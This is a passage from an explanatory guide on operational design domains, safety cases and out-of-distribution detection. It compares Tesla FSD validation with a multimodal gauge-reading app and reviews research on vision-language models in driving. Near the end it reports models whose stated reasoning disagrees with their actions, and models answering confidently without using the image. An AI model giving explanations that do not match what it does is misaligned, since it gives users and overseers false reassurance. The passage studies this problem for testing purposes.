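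Monitoring in service can find scenarios that nobody listed, but only after the public has been exposed to them. It also depends on the company recognising and recording failures. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. Crash counts also depend on the definition used. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses a window that opens 15 seconds before the crash begins. Only NHTSA would therefore count a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over.

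These methods complement each other because they have different weak points. A maker can use road data to correct the scenario frequencies and turn each newly discovered failure into a scenario for the simulator. Adding up the miles from all three would be a mistake, since a simulated mile doesn't provide the same information as a real one.

### A boundary for a multimodal model

The builder of a gauge reader can copy much of this approach by writing an ODD for one type of dial, deriving scenarios from it and keeping a safety case up to date. Some limits are easy to enforce without the model. The app can check which camera took the photograph, whether the lamp was on and which factory the worker is in, just as a robotaxi can use its position to stay inside a permitted area.

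A general multimodal model has no natural boundary of this kind. Its supplier could define the ODD as "questions about images", but this is too broad to test. The supplier could instead exclude every use it hasn't tested, but then the product would no longer be a general assistant.

Cars also have the advantage that traffic limits what can happen on a road and physics limits how fast it can happen, while users can completely change a request to a chat assistant from one sentence to the next. A car outside its ODD can usually slow down and stop, which is not always safe but is a definite action that engineers can test. For a general model, the corresponding action is to decline or refer the question to a person, and the right choice depends on the question. Declining can also be unsafe, for example if a model declines to read a boiler gauge and nobody then checks it.

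The most practical solution is probably to follow the AI Act, which regulates high-risk systems according to their intended purpose, and give each application its own operational design domain (ODD) and safety case. This does not work for an application that accepts any question.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some limits can only be checked from the image itself. A location map can't show that a dial is fogged, so software has to recognise from the photograph that it is unsuitable. FSD has a similar task when glare degrades its cameras, because it has no radar to check them against.

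Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. The simplest method, tested by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier assigns a low probability even to the most likely class. This works better than guessing, but a network can also assign a very high probability to one class when the image is unfamiliar.

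Large-scale pretraining has improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested whether models could tell apart two collections of small photographs with similar subjects. A large pretrained model raised the AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia networks, from about 0.85 to more than 0.96. Results on larger photographs depend heavily on how unfamiliar the inputs are. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of many detection methods, one of the better methods reached an AUC of about 0.96 on images very different from the training set, but only about 0.78 on images that resembled it.

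Detectors with these AUCs would miss many unfamiliar images. If a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar images, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 catches about 80% of the unfamiliar ones, and one with an AUC of 0.78 catches only about 29%. A gauge reader is more likely to face the harder case, because unsuitable photographs of a dial still resemble suitable ones.

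Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in some settings, no method can reliably learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs. One difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If a gauge in psi looks the same as one in bar, no detector can determine from the photograph alone which one is outside the ODD.

"Unfamiliar" also differs from "outside the stated conditions". A new brand of gauge may be unfamiliar to the model but within the ODD, and the model may still read it correctly. Fogged dials may be common in the training data but excluded from the ODD because the model reads them badly. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that detectors did much worse when they also had to accept familiar objects in altered styles or conditions. A buyer should therefore ask how many photographs from outside the ODD the system accepts and how many good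 ones it rejects, both measured on the actual application.

### Vision-language models in driving

Carmakers hope that models trained on very broad data will handle rare situations better than older systems. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* reports that version 15's new vision encoder, which turns camera images into numbers, was trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla uses the same encoder in FSD, its robotaxis and its humanoid robot. The company claims 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases, but has not defined a critical case or said what it used as the baseline. Even if the figure is right, a weakness in how the encoder handles glare could affect both the cars and the robot.

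Version 15 also shows the driver a realistic video of the car's surroundings, generated by the same network that drives the car. The video could help the driver see what the system is about to do, but it is a poor independent check because a vehicle that the network fails to detect in fog may also be missing from the video.

Some developers have the model explain its decisions in words. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes out its reasoning and plans the car's path. Further training improved the agreement between the two by 37%. That is useful progress, but a buyer can't tell from a relative gain how often they still disagree. If a model writes that it will yield to a cyclist and then plans to drive on, the explanation gives false reassurance. A gauge-reading model could similarly write that the needle is between 4 and 5 and then return 6.

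*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models rely on what the camera shows. It gave 12 models more than 20,000 questions about road scenes, with clean images, degraded images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image, apparently based on general knowledge and clues in the question. On a typical road, "the car ahead is moving" is a good guess, so a model that isn't using the camera can score well on a test made up of typical scenes.

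The models showed some ability to detect that an image was degraded, but tended to report it only when asked directly. A builder can therefore have the app ask whether the dial is legible before it asks for the pressure. The builder then has to test that question on fogged and clear dials, because a model that can give a false pressure reading can also wrongly classify a dial as legible.
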